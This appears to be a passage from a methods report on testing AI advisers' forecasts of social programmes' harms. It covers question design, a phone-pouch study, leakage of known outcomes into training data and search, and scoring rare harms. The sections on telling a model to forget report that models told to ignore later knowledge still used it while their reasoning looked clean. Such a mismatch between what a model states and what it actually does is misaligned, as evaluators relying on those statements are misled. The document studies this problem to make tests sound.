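A minister might reasonably ask whether paying people will undermine trust in vaccines, but nobody could score the answer unless the question also specified seven details.

- **Intervention:** what people receive, and how much of it. A guaranteed $20 is a different programme from a lottery ticket.
- **Comparison:** what happens otherwise. As with the boot camps, a good alternative can make a programme look harmful.
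- **Population:** who is affected, and where.
- **Outcome:** what someone will measure, and with what instrument. "Trust" could mean a survey answer or a second dose in the official records.
- **Date:** when the measurement takes place.
- **Unit:** percentage points, days or SDs.
- **Threshold:** how large or how certain a change must be to count as harm.

Testers leave the threshold vague more often than any other part of a question. "Attendance will fall" could mean that the estimated effect is negative, that it is negative and statistically significant, or that the fall is large enough for a head teacher to care about, and the same study can give a different answer to each. A null result rules out a large harm only if the confidence interval is narrow. Asking for separate probabilities of harm, benefit and no clear difference prevents the tester from treating every null result as proof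 of safety, especially if the answer key also records the interval.

The exact format of the question seems to matter less. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) randomly varied how they asked for forecasts of three experiments. Neither switching between raw units and SDs nor changing the reference values made much difference, but forecasters who answered on a slider gave higher numbers when it covered a wider range. Mentioning a range of "likely" effects in a written question might sway a language model in the same way, so it is safer to leave the range out.

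Whoever writes the questions should work from the trial's registered plan and should not know the results. Otherwise they may be tempted to ask about whatever turned out to be interesting. But many questions written this way will go unanswered, because researchers often report something slightly different from what they planned. Vivalt began with 14,103 such questions, and only 1,459 remained after matching and screening.

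### Naming consequences and giving probabilities

An adviser can fail to mention an effect, or it can misjudge how likely an effect is once someone else has mentioned it. A tester needs to check for these failures separately, because a question such as "Will suspensions rise?" already suggests to the adviser that suspensions are worth worrying about.

The naming task should therefore come first, in a session where the adviser sees only a description of the programme. The tester asks for a fixed number of consequences, perhaps ten, each with a direction, an affected group and a rough date. Without a limit, an adviser could list a hundred harms and almost certainly include a real one. Two people who do not know the results then compare the list with the outcomes in the study's plan, using a rule for what counts as a match. For example, "Students will be unhappy at first" is a fair match for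 a fall in a well-being survey during the first year, but "there may be resistance" is too vague to match anything.

For the probability task, the tester opens a new session and asks about every outcome in the plan, including those that did not change. Asking only about the outcomes that changed would reveal to the adviser that they had changed.

An adviser that gives good probabilities but names few real effects can help an official who already knows what to ask. If it instead names the right effects but gives poor probabilities, its list may still help in deciding what an evaluation should measure.

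### A worked example: lockable phone pouches

By 2026, nearly 5,000 American schools had students lock their phones in magnetically sealed fabric pouches until the end of the day. In *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026) studied public middle and high schools that adopted the pouches in the school years ending in 2023, 2024 and 2025. They registered their main outcomes before estimating any effects, which makes the study convenient for a test, and Vivalt included it in hers.

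Allcott and colleagues compared the change at schools that adopted pouches with the change at similar schools that did not. If suspension rates rose by 1 percentage point at schools with pouches and 0.6 points at the others, the estimated effect would be 0.4 points. Because this was not a randomized trial, the method assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the pouches. The groups had followed similar trends beforehand on most outcomes, but there were signs of a difference in classroom attention, so that result is less reliable.

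The study's registered outcomes yield six questions. Here is one in full:

> Public middle and high schools in the United States start locking students' phones in pouches for the whole school day, in a school year ending in 2023, 2024 or 2025. Compared with similar schools that do not adopt pouches, will their rate of disciplinary incidents be higher, lower or not clearly different, on average, from the year of adoption to spring 2025? Give three probabilities that add up to 100 percent. The difference is measured in standard deviations of school-level rates. It counts as "higher" (harm) or "lower" (benefit) only if its 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero.

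The other five change only the outcome, except that attendance is in percentage points. The tester must also decide which outcomes are targets. Well-being could reasonably be one, since many supporters of phone bans hope to improve it. This example treats learning as the target, so the other four outcomes are side effects.

| Outcome | Role | Published estimate (95% interval) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
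| Test scores | Target | −0.004 (−0.024 to 0.016) | No clear difference |
| Classroom attention | Target | −0.088 (−0.255 to 0.079) | No clear difference |
| Disciplinary incidents | Side effect | 0.059 (0.012 to 0.106) | Harm |
| Attendance | Side effect | −0.138 points (−0.332 to 0.056) | No clear difference |
| Well-being | Side effect | −0.305 (−0.699 to 0.089) | No clear difference |
| Online bullying | Side effect | −0.039 (−0.219 to 0.141) | No clear difference |

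Allcott and colleagues coded their survey outcomes so that higher numbers are better, so the −0.039 in the bullying row means that students thought online bullying was very slightly more likely. A tester who overlooked this would record it as a small improvement. The estimates also look bigger in school-level SDs, because school averages vary less than individual students do. In student-level SDs, the test-score estimate would be about half as large, and the survey and discipline estimates about a third as large.

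Only the question about discipline resolves as harm, and the harm is small. The suspension rate rose by about 0.33 percentage points, or 11 percent more suspensions than before. If the threshold had been half a percentage point, the answer would have been no. The rise may come from teachers punishing students for breaking the new phone rule, not from worse behaviour in general.

Different dates would have changed other answers. Attendance fell by 0.193 points in the first year (the interval just excludes zero), so a question about that year would have resolved as harm. Well-being dropped by about 0.60 in the first year but was about 0.49 higher by the third. The choice of population also matters. Test scores fell slightly in middle schools (−0.024, again just significant), while maths scores rose in high schools (0.048). Allcott and colleagues advise more caution about these finer results,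 because examining enough years and subgroups will turn up some significant differences by chance.

Human predictions are a useful comparison for an AI's. While choosing their survey outcomes, Allcott and colleagues asked 152 teachers and administrators to imagine a school going from no phone restrictions to a complete ban, and to rate how likely various survey answers were to change. They rated classroom attention and online bullying among the most likely to change, but neither clearly did. However, they were judging a bigger change than most schools made. Among adopters whose teachers answered a separate survey, about 62 percent already required phones to stay out of sight. A question therefore needs to state both the old policy and the new one.

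A tester could add a seventh question about critics' warning that students would find ways around the pouches. Some probably did, but phone use still fell a great deal. By the third year, location signals from phones on school grounds during lessons had dropped by roughly 30 percent, even though the data include adults' phones and some phones that were on but not in use. Teachers recalled that the share of students using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61 to 13 percent. Their memories may exaggerate the change, but both measures are evidence against the prediction that pouches would make little difference.

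### What published results cannot settle

Some consequences can't be checked because nobody measured them. Allcott and colleagues suggest that students without phones might turn to videos or social media on their laptops, and that strict enforcement might damage their trust in teachers. Neither was among the registered outcomes. The researchers had 234 survey questions to choose from and dropped those they thought very unlikely to respond to a phone ban. This was sensible, but it makes a study less likely to detect effects the researchers did not expect, which are the ones an AI adviser would be most useful for finding. If an adviser names an unmeasured effect, the tester should mark it as unresolved rather than wrong, and report the number of such items.

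Even when a study measures an outcome, it may have little data on it. The attendance estimate uses 201,483 yearly records from schools, while the well-being estimate uses only 3,382, all from schools that had chosen to run a particular company's surveys. The small number of records helps explain why the well-being interval is so wide.

Effects on a whole system are even harder to measure, because comparing schools reveals only how they differ. Suppose phone pouches in half of a town's schools make group chats quieter for every teenager during the day. If well-being rises by 0.2 SD in those schools and by 0.1 SD in the others, the estimated effect will be 0.1 SD, only half of the benefit in the schools with pouches. The comparison would likewise miss harm that spread between schools. A law that takes effect everywhere at once may leave no comparison group. Hirschman blamed the 1834 workhouse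 law for internal strife and a loss of community, but nobody could observe the same England without it.

Answers can also change after a test is over. The fall and recovery in well-being were measured largely in different schools. Schools that adopted pouches in 2023 saw little change at first and improved later, while those that adopted them in 2025 saw a large fall, and the study had no later results for them. Results from the 2025 adopters' next two years could confirm the recovery or show that it was limited to the early adopters. Cambridge-Somerville's apparent effect on early death also became less certain when researchers studied it again decades later.

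For each question, a tester should record which version of which study supplied the answer, and keep the adviser's original forecasts. When a finding changes, the tester can rescore those forecasts against the new answer and publish both scores. Collecting new forecasts would not be a fair substitute, because the adviser might by then have access to the first result.

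## Keeping the known outcome out of the test

A tester who wants to know how well teachers can predict the effects of phone pouches can look for teachers who have not heard the results, and can ask them to confirm that. Neither step works well with a language model, because its training data covers much of the public web and few developers let outsiders search that data.

Historians have a version of this problem. As Göttlich, Loibner and Voth note in *History LLMs*, someone who studies the 1938 Munich Agreement cannot forget that the Second World War followed. Historians are aware of this knowledge and can try to allow for it, whereas asking a language model often does not reveal what it has learned.

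Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, gave models multiple-choice questions about American economic facts, such as the inflation rate in June 2023. They adjusted for questions that a simple rule such as "no change since last month" would get right. After this adjustment, GPT-5 answered 76 percent correctly, against about 27 percent for guessing, but when it also had to mark whether it knew each answer, it marked only 38 percent as known. It was right on 61 percent of the facts it had marked as unknown. For example, it marked Intel's share price at the end of January 2021 as unknown, then chose the correct figure, $55.51, from four options.

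A tester therefore can't rely on asking, and has to work out how the outcome might have reached the model.

### How the outcome gets in

A model can learn a programme's result most directly when its training data includes the evaluation or a news story that reports it. But text that never states the result can also help the model guess it. For example, an article about something else may mention that a state stopped funding the programme after two years, or that officials came to regret it.

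Even a slight leak of the outcome can greatly improve a forecast's score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) describes leakage as a pull on the forecast towards the true outcome. Suppose a model without a leak gives a programme a 20 percent chance of backfiring, and it backfires. The Brier score, which penalises error, is 0.64. With full recall of the result, the model would forecast 100 percent and score 0. A partial leak might move the forecast halfway, to 60 percent, and lower the score to 0.16, removing three-quarters of the penalty. In general, a pull of w (0 for no leak, 1 for perfect recall) removes a share w(2 − w) of the penalty, so a pull of 0.3 removes 51 percent.

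Leakage helps a forecaster most when the outcome is surprising, because that is when a forecast made without knowing the outcome is penalised most. If such a forecast gives a 5 percent chance of backfire to a programme that turns out harmless, its penalty is only 0.0025, and knowing the answer could hardly reduce it. Leakage therefore makes forecasters look better than they are mainly on programmes that backfired unexpectedly, which are the cases the test is about.

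Zhang and Stadie checked this by training two copies of one model on matching news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, with the outcomes stated in only one copy's documents. One such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 per question improved it by 0.063. That larger gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth, though the formula had predicted an even larger gain on the hardest. Any large training set probably contains far more than 64 documents about a programme as famous as Scared Straight.

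Many AI advisers can search the web, which may also reveal the outcome, so testers usually try to restrict them to pages from before the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) audited the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, a paper at the computational linguistics conference ACL. They took 393 Metaculus questions with known answers, set the filter to the day each question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about the answer.

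For 71 percent of the questions on Google and 81 percent on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major leakage, meaning enough information to strongly infer the answer. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41 percent of the questions on Google and 55 percent on DuckDuckGo. The rater's scores matched human scores on 76 percent of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the problem is clearly common.

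Later information leaked into pages in several ways. A database of missile launches first appeared in 2017, but its owners kept adding launches until 2023. A 2016 article about North Korea contained no later information, but a "related articles" box beside it mentioned a missile test in December 2023. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which was enough to answer a question about whether one would start by 2024. Leaks were more common for older questions because pages had had more time to pick up later news. About 46 percent of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27 percent for 2025.

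El Lahib and colleagues tested how leaks affect scores by giving pages to the model gpt-oss-120b. Its Brier score was 0.108 (0.10 in their abstract) with only the pages that leaked strongly, and 0.242 with only clean pages, almost the same as the 0.244 it scored without any search. The comparison covers only 93 questions, all chosen because a page revealed the answer, and a real search would have mixed the few leaky pages with dozens of clean ones. It therefore shows how much a leak can improve a score, but doesn't measure how much date-filtered search inflates apparent accuracy in an average test.

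Even when old pages are unaltered, search results can reveal the outcome, because today's search engines may rank pages using later information. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" with a filter for pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic. Similarly, a search for old articles about prison visits might rank the sceptical ones first because later readers found them prescient.

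The wording of a question can also give the outcome away. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A test in 2025 could use this question only if the answer was already known, and since she would not have turned 100 until 2026, the answer had to be no. The researchers found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10 percent in another, allowed this kind of deduction.

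Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports are worse, because news is mostly about things that happened. On one such set, even weak classifiers got more than 80 percent of the yes-or-no answers right by exploiting shortcuts in the questions. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask in advance. Questions about social programmes can give away the answer in a similar way. Asking whether a counselling scheme for boys raised their death rate before age 35 would make a shrewd forecaster suspect that it did. Writing questions from a trial's registered plan avoids most of this problem.

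### Using only new results

The most reliable remedy is to test the adviser on trials whose results became public after its training ended, but that date is hard to know. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff to warn users about outdated answers, and it may not cover data they added in later stages of training.

Paleka and colleagues told GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023, that its cutoff was November 2023. It then gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. This may have been a lucky guess, because the press had discussed a possible visit in October. A model's release date is a safer limit than its official cutoff, provided that the developer does not later add news to the model's standing instructions. Anthropic reportedly did so with a version of Claude whose cutoff was November 2024, telling it who had become president in January 2025.

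Relying on stated cutoffs can also rule out more test cases than necessary. Qian and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B did no better than guessing on economic facts from after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff was December 2023. Testing on outcomes from 2022 could still be unsafe, because a model that can't recall a monthly exchange rate may have learned the findings of a much-discussed trial.

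Researchers may present results at a conference or post a draft years before a journal publishes them, so the date that matters is when any results first became public. Even if the outcome wasn't in the model's training data, the model may repeat predictions that experts published before the trial ended, which would make a comparison with those experts circular.

This remedy leaves few usable cases, and they don't stay usable for long. The newest advisers have the fewest, and each new release rules out more. This is one reason Vivalt ended up with only 39 papers. If the programmes in those papers had backfired as often as the ones in Welsh and Rocque's review, one or two of the 39 would have done so.

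Slow effects are even harder to test because they can take forty years to appear. New follow-ups of old programmes partly solve this problem. For example, researchers are tracing the Cambridge-Somerville men's crimes into old age, and the result they eventually publish can't be in any earlier model's training data. However, the harm that McCord found when the men were in middle age is a strong hint about that result.

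### Telling the model to forget

A tester who wants to use older cases might tell the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tried this with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. Some had resolved before all the models' knowledge cutoffs and the rest after. Without that instruction, the models scored far better on the older questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48 percent of the gap.

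Reading the model's reasoning does not help to spot the leak. About 98 percent of the explanations contained no reference to later events, yet the gap remained. It was larger for models trained to reason at length (0.086 in Brier score) than for the others (0.064), although their explanations referred to later events slightly less often. The instruction closed only a third of the gap for politics, compared with 91 percent for business. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily reported events is the hardest to suppress, which would make it difficult to test a model on famous social programmes.

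Some of the remaining gap may not be leakage, because models also have more legitimate background knowledge about the period their training data covers than about the months after it. Qian and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about the same facts with and without a pretend date. Adding a line such as "Assume that today is May 31, 2023" cut the share of answers that GPT-5 marked as already known from 39 percent to 1 percent, but its accuracy only fell from 76 percent to 75. The instruction changed how the model described its answers but hardly changed the answers, because the outcomes are stored in the model's parameters (the numbers set during training), which a prompt does not alter.

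*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), a working paper from the Bank of Russia, describes a simple way to check whether a model follows such an instruction. Eliseev and Seleznev gave models a few economic statistics and told them to use no other knowledge from after, say, May 2002. One version of the prompt gave today's date as May 2005, the true date of the statistics, and another gave a date far in the future. A model that followed the instruction would make the same forecasts both times, because it would use no information about either date beyond the statistics. None of the models tested did. A tester could do the same with a description of a mentoring scheme. Failing the test would be strong evidence that a model isn't following the instruction, but a model could pass and still not be following it.

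Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, took a more thorough approach. Their system splits the model's reasoning into separate factual claims, looks up when each became public, and bases the final forecast only on claims that were public before the forecast date. They measured leakage as the share of the reasoning's influence on the forecast that came from later facts. For a Qwen model with date-filtered search, the checks cut leakage from 13.1 to 1.8 percent and reduced accuracy by only 1.5 points. They also confirmed that search alone can cause leakage. On questions that resolved after the models' training cutoffs, so that the models could not have remembered the outcomes, date-filtered search still produced leakage of 17 to 19 percent.

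Checking claims costs many extra searches and model calls for each forecast. It also cannot catch knowledge that the model uses but never states.

### Training a model to respect dates

If an instruction is not enough, developers can train the model to follow it. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) describes a method in which the model answers each question several times and lists dated evidence for every answer. A separate checker then counts the facts from after the permitted date. If any answer in the group contains such a fact, the reward for each answer depends only on how many it contains. A clean answer earns 1, an answer with one leaked fact earns 0.61, and answers with more earn less. Accuracy counts only when every answer in the group is clean, so the model cannot earn more by using leaked facts to improve its forecast.

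Zhang and Stadie trained two Qwen models to rank shares, predict athletes' salaries and forecast court decisions. When the models had only an instruction about the cutoff date, between 2 and 13 percent of the facts they cited came from after that date. Training reduced this to between 0.6 and 3.7 percent.

These figures count only the leaked facts that the model writes down, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that a lack of leaked facts in the text is weak evidence that the model didn't use any. There is reason to suspect hidden leakage in the share-ranking task, because it covers the six months to June 2020, when the pandemic reached the stock market. On a scale where random ranking scores 0.5, the trained models scored about 0.63, while untrained ones scored just under 0.5 on share rankings from after their cutoffs. Zhang and Stadie interpret the difference as genuine prediction. But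 a model that remembers which companies the pandemic hurt could also score well by choosing older facts that support the correct ranking.

The method requires about six hours of training for each model and task, a set of dated examples, and an outside checker. It works only on models whose parameters are public. Many governments will want advice from a closed commercial model, and testing a retrained open model gives little evidence of how well a closed one would perform.

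### Correcting the score afterwards

Another option is to accept some leakage, where a model has seen outcomes in its training data, and subtract the benefit from its score. Zhang and Stadie's work on backtesting shows that comparing scores on questions from before and after the training cutoff doesn't isolate that benefit. They scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved after their cutoffs, so none could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, by up to 0.061, because their training data was more informative about the period just after the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie also proved that scores alone can never separate this legitimate advantage from leakage, however many questions the test has.

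Correcting for leakage requires information from outside the test, such as the scores of a second model that cannot have read the answers. Suppose an adviser's Brier score worsens from 0.12 on questions from before its training cutoff to 0.20 on later ones. If a control model that has not read the answers to either set goes from 0.17 to 0.20, then 0.03 of the adviser's 0.08 decline is because the later questions are harder. The other 0.05 is the estimated leakage, so the adviser's corrected score on the older questions is 0.17.

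This assumes that, without leakage, both models' performance would have changed by the same amount. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in one model when they compared it with a control they had matched to it. When they used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the control instead, the estimated leakage rose to 0.055.

The other reference point is the model's cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, so a sudden loss of accuracy at the cutoff points to leakage. Zhang and Stadie found a sudden loss of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its cutoff in December 2025. They found none for three other models, but their method could have missed leakage that raised accuracy by 0.05 or more.

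Neither correction works for a test on famous old programmes. Every capable model has a training cutoff decades after the Scared Straight trials, so there are no questions near the cutoff to compare and no capable control model trained without accounts of the trials.

### Models that have read only old text

A model whose training data stops in 1913 can't have learned what happened in 1914. Several groups have trained such models from scratch. Further training a modern model on old books is much cheaper, but *Lüshi-1840* (2026) points out that this does not create a real cutoff, because the modern knowledge remains.

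Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model called TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from 1700 to 1913. To teach it to answer questions without importing modern ideas, they took the answers from old documents and rejected any that used words not in the source, apart from a short list of common ones. Göttlich and colleagues trained a family of models, Ranke-4B, on 80 billion tokens, with training cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931.

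Even these models contain some information from after their cutoff dates. TypewriterLM produced answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to library records that date a journal by its first issue, which let later volumes pass the filter. One version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and listed his laws, and the largest version contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

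The more serious problem is that these models are weak. Luo and colleagues asked several of them about historical events and counted an answer as correct if it gave the right year and some real information about the event.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Events before the cutoff recalled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 5.6% |
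| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 6.2% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% |

No model in the table correctly recalled more than 0.1 percent of events after its cutoff. But TypewriterLM recalled only one in sixteen of the earlier events, so its failure to recall later ones is weak evidence that its training data contains no text from after the cutoff.

Poor scans of old books are part of the problem. Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30 percent as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human ones, and that simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. They also expect larger collections of text to help, and in April 2026 they estimated that they could gather enough to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT.

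Models with more recent cutoffs exist too, mainly for finance. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists ChronoGPT, with a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and TiMaGPT, with yearly versions from 2011 to 2022. Both are small, and when Qian and colleagues tested them on economic facts, the models did no better than guessing, even for years before their cutoffs. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) treats each version as out of date after its first year, so a tester with cases from thirty different years would need about thirty models.

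### Asking about Scared Straight in 1978

No suitable model exists for testing whether an AI trained only on text from before 1978 could have predicted that Scared Straight would backfire. In the model families that Luo and colleagues and *Wieszcz-XIX* describe, no model has a cutoff between 1963 and 1999, and those with cutoffs in the 1950s and early 1960s can't write answers. Copyright is one obstacle to building a suitable model. Levine and colleagues chose a cutoff at the end of 1930 because American works up to then are in the public domain, and a builder would need permission for much of what people wrote in the next 47 years.

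If somebody built a test question from this case anyway, it would describe the New Jersey visits and ask whether the teenagers who went would be more likely to commit a new offence within six months than similar teenagers who did not. It would leave out the name "Scared Straight", which the documentary made famous.

The model's training text might include local news about the visits, which were already under way. It could include the early reports on Cambridge-Somerville, which found no effect, but not McCord's later evidence of harm. It would probably not include the result of the 1960s Michigan trial, which was in an internal report, because collections of old text consist mostly of library books. Such books make up over 99 percent of TypewriterLM's collection. The builder could add the Michigan report by hand, but would know to look for it only because later trials made it important. A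 fair procedure would add every corrections department report from the period that the builder could find, including those on programmes that worked.

Because the model is weak, its answer would be very hard to interpret. An estimated 5 percent chance of backfire could mean that the evidence available in 1977 contained no warning, that the training data missed the warning, or that the model couldn't use it. An estimate of 80 percent could result from good reasoning, a tendency to predict harm for every programme, or later text that leaked into the training data.

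Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on today's web, using the same design and the same amount of computation. The twin did better than talkie on standard tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved its lead. A similar twin of the 1977 model would be a useful control because its training data would include the results of the trials. If even this twin failed to answer that prison visits tend to backfire, the 1977 model's failure would reflect its small size and would not show whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. If the twin answered correctly, a wrong answer from the 1977 model would still have several possible explanations.

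The tester would also need to check that the 1977 model could do simpler tasks, such as reading a short evaluation and identifying which group did worse. One forecast can be right by luck, so the test would have to include dozens of other programmes from the same years. With models as weak as those available in 2026, the test might show what people wrote about juvenile crime in the 1970s, but it could not settle whether a capable adviser would have given a warning.

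### Checking a published test

Someone reading a report that an AI adviser predicted the effects of past programmes can ask:

- When did the first trace of each result become public, including drafts and talks, and was that after the model's release?
- Could the adviser search the web? If so, did the testers use copies of pages saved before the results came out, or only a date filter?
- Had the people who wrote the questions seen the results, and could the testers have scored every possible answer on the day of the test?
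- Does the case for a clean test rest on an instruction to ignore later knowledge, on the model's denial that it knew, or on reasoning that looks clean? None of these is enough.
- Do the forecasts change when only the stated date changes?
- How much of the good score comes from famous programmes with surprising results?
- If the testers corrected for leakage, what did they compare the adviser with, and how large a leak could they have missed?
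- If the model had read only old text, how well did it answer questions about things that text covers?

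## Scoring warnings when harm is rare

A tester needs separate scores for an adviser's lists of consequences and for its probabilities. When few programmes do harm, every commonly used score can make a poor adviser look good or a useful one look bad.

### Scoring lists of consequences

Recall is the share of real effects that the adviser named, and precision is the share of named effects that were real. Suppose an adviser lists ten possible harms of phone pouches, and Allcott and colleagues measured four of them: more disciplinary incidents, lower attendance, lower well-being and more online bullying. Only the rise in disciplinary incidents was clear, so precision is one in four. Recall is 100 percent, because there was no other clear harm among the study's main results. The six unmeasured harms count towards neither figure. Recall could only have been 0 or 100 percent with one real harm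 to find, so a tester has to combine results from many programmes.

Scoring by recall alone rewards methods for listing many possible harms. *Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions* (Shu, 2026) presents a benchmark of 96 public policies and seven "channels" through which a policy can go wrong, such as capture by organised interests, gaming of the rules and costs shifted onto other people. One method tested, a simulator that follows fixed rules, gets scores that depend heavily on how many channels it may name for each policy.

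| Channels named | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 1.000 | 0.424 |
| Top three | 0.846 | 0.681 |
| Top two | 0.741 | 0.786 |

Naming all seven channels requires no knowledge of the policy. The precision of 0.424 only means that about three of the seven count as real for the average policy, and picking channels at random would be equally precise. Two more conventional methods, a risk register and a causal-loop analysis, had a precision of 0.417, so their choices were no better than random.

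These figures are not evidence that anyone can foresee harm, because the benchmark contains no measured outcomes. Shu coded the cases, and a channel counts as real if that coding marks it as important, whether or not the policy later went wrong in that way. The simulator also works from Shu's ratings of each policy, so a high score may only mean that Shu's judgements are consistent with each other. Shu acknowledges that independent experts still need to code the cases.

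*PPCR-IM* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to trace a policy's consequences to social indicators. On 1,027 policy episodes, the system covered 90 percent of the expected indicators and 60 percent of the overlooked ones, against 85 and 35 percent for GPT 5.1 asked directly. The paper's third measure rises as the system covers more indicators than the government emphasised. Listing more indicators can raise all three scores, and none of them measures precision, so the system's lead could come partly from longer lists.

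The opposite problem is an adviser that almost never gives a warning. *GPS-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict how interested parties will respond to bills. Given one form of background information, DeepSeek-V3 correctly predicted inaction in 91 percent of the cases where a party did nothing. But it predicted inaction in nearly every case, and its F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, was 0.05 out of 1. Given a short record of each party's past actions instead, it recognised only 60 percent of the inactive cases, but its F1 score rose to 0.19.

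Fixing the length of the list, as suggested earlier, prevents both problems. The tester can also write one generic list of the same length, with entries such as "staff will resent the extra work", and score it on every programme. An adviser that doesn't score higher than the generic list hasn't shown that it understands the particular programme.

### A thousand programmes

Suppose 38 of 1,000 programmes backfire, which is the rate in Welsh and Rocque's review. An adviser issues a warning for 80 percent of those 38 and for 20 percent of the other 962. That makes about 223 warnings, of which about 30 (14 percent) are right and about 192 are false alarms.

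The adviser is still useful. A programme that draws a warning has a 14 percent chance of backfiring, compared with 3.8 percent for all programmes and 1 percent for those that draw no warning. But an official who expects most warnings to be right will soon stop listening. For half of them to be right, with the adviser still catching 80 percent of backfires, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20 percent to about 3 percent.

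Accuracy, the share of programmes the adviser classifies correctly, is misleading here. This adviser scores 80 percent, while one that never warns scores 96 percent. The mix of cases in the test also affects how often warnings are right. In the sample suggested earlier, with 22 harmful cases and 66 others, the same adviser's warnings would be right 57 percent of the time unless the tester restored the original proportions.

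The Brier score has a similar weakness. If a share b of programmes backfire, an adviser that always answers b scores b(1 − b). When b is 3.8 percent, that score is about 0.037, which looks excellent even though the adviser detects nothing. The last two advisers in the table issue the same warnings as the one above them but attach different probabilities to them.

| Forecast | All 1,000 | The 38 backfires | The other 962 |
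|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.038 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Always 3.8% | 0.037 | 0.925 | 0.001 |
| 14% with a warning, 1% without | 0.034 | 0.788 | 0.004 |
| 80% with a warning, 1% without | 0.132 | 0.228 | 0.128 |

Catching four-fifths of the backfires improves an adviser's overall score by only 0.003, and only if the probabilities it gives with its warnings reflect that most warnings will be wrong. If it puts the chance of backfire at 80 percent each time it warns, it scores far worse than an adviser with no information about individual programmes.

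Gains are similarly small with real data. *Predicting HIV viral non-suppression in Uganda* tested four models that predict which patients will still have high levels of the virus, as 6.4 percent did. Giving every patient a 6.4 percent risk would score 0.060. Three of the models scored 0.055, and the fourth scored 0.063, which is worse than giving everyone the same risk.

The Brier score also hardly distinguishes a small risk from none. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows that the average penalty for missing the true probability is only the square of the error. If the true probability is 3.8 percent, the penalty for a forecast of 0 percent is 0.0014. The penalty for a forecast of 8 percent is slightly larger, 0.0018, although the official would at least learn from it that a risk exists. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes from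 cases like this that the score can't be trusted to choose between two forecasts of a rare event.

The logarithmic score corrects this. It depends on the logarithm of the probability an adviser gave to what actually happened, so the penalty for giving 0 percent to something that then happens is infinite. A single mistake in the answer key, such as a wrongly recorded backfire, could therefore ruin an adviser's result. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration together, because each has faults.

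A more useful forecast can score worse on calibration. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, 100 cardinals enter a conclave and one becomes pope. Giving each cardinal a 1 percent chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5 percent to everyone else. This forecast is more useful but looks miscalibrated, because one in five of the front-runners wins instead of one in ten. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the two forecasts correctly, with 0.0085 for the better-informed one and 0.0099 for the uniform one.

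### Comparing with the base rate

A Brier score therefore means little until the tester compares it with the score for quoting the base rate on the same questions. Hoessly warns against comparing scores across datasets where the event is not equally common. If only 1 percent of programmes in another test backfired, an adviser with no skill could quote that rate for every programme and score 0.010, better than any adviser in the table.

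Averaging scores across different kinds of question hides skill at predicting harm. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which 50 questions are coin flips and 50 concern events with a 5 percent chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips averages about 0.125, where lower is better. Another forecaster cannot tell which rare events will happen but improves the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15, and ranks higher with an average of about 0.10. A test that mixes questions about whether a programme will backfire with questions such as whether it will open on time would have the same problem.

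The tester should report results for the harmful cases separately, as the table does, but never as the only results, because an adviser that always predicted harm would do best on them. The c statistic is also useful. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful programme was given a higher probability of harm than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. It is 80 percent for both advisers that issue warnings and 50 percent for both that don't. The c statistic doesn't measure whether the probabilities are too high or too low, so it can supplement the Brier score but not replace it.

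### Weighting misses and false alarms

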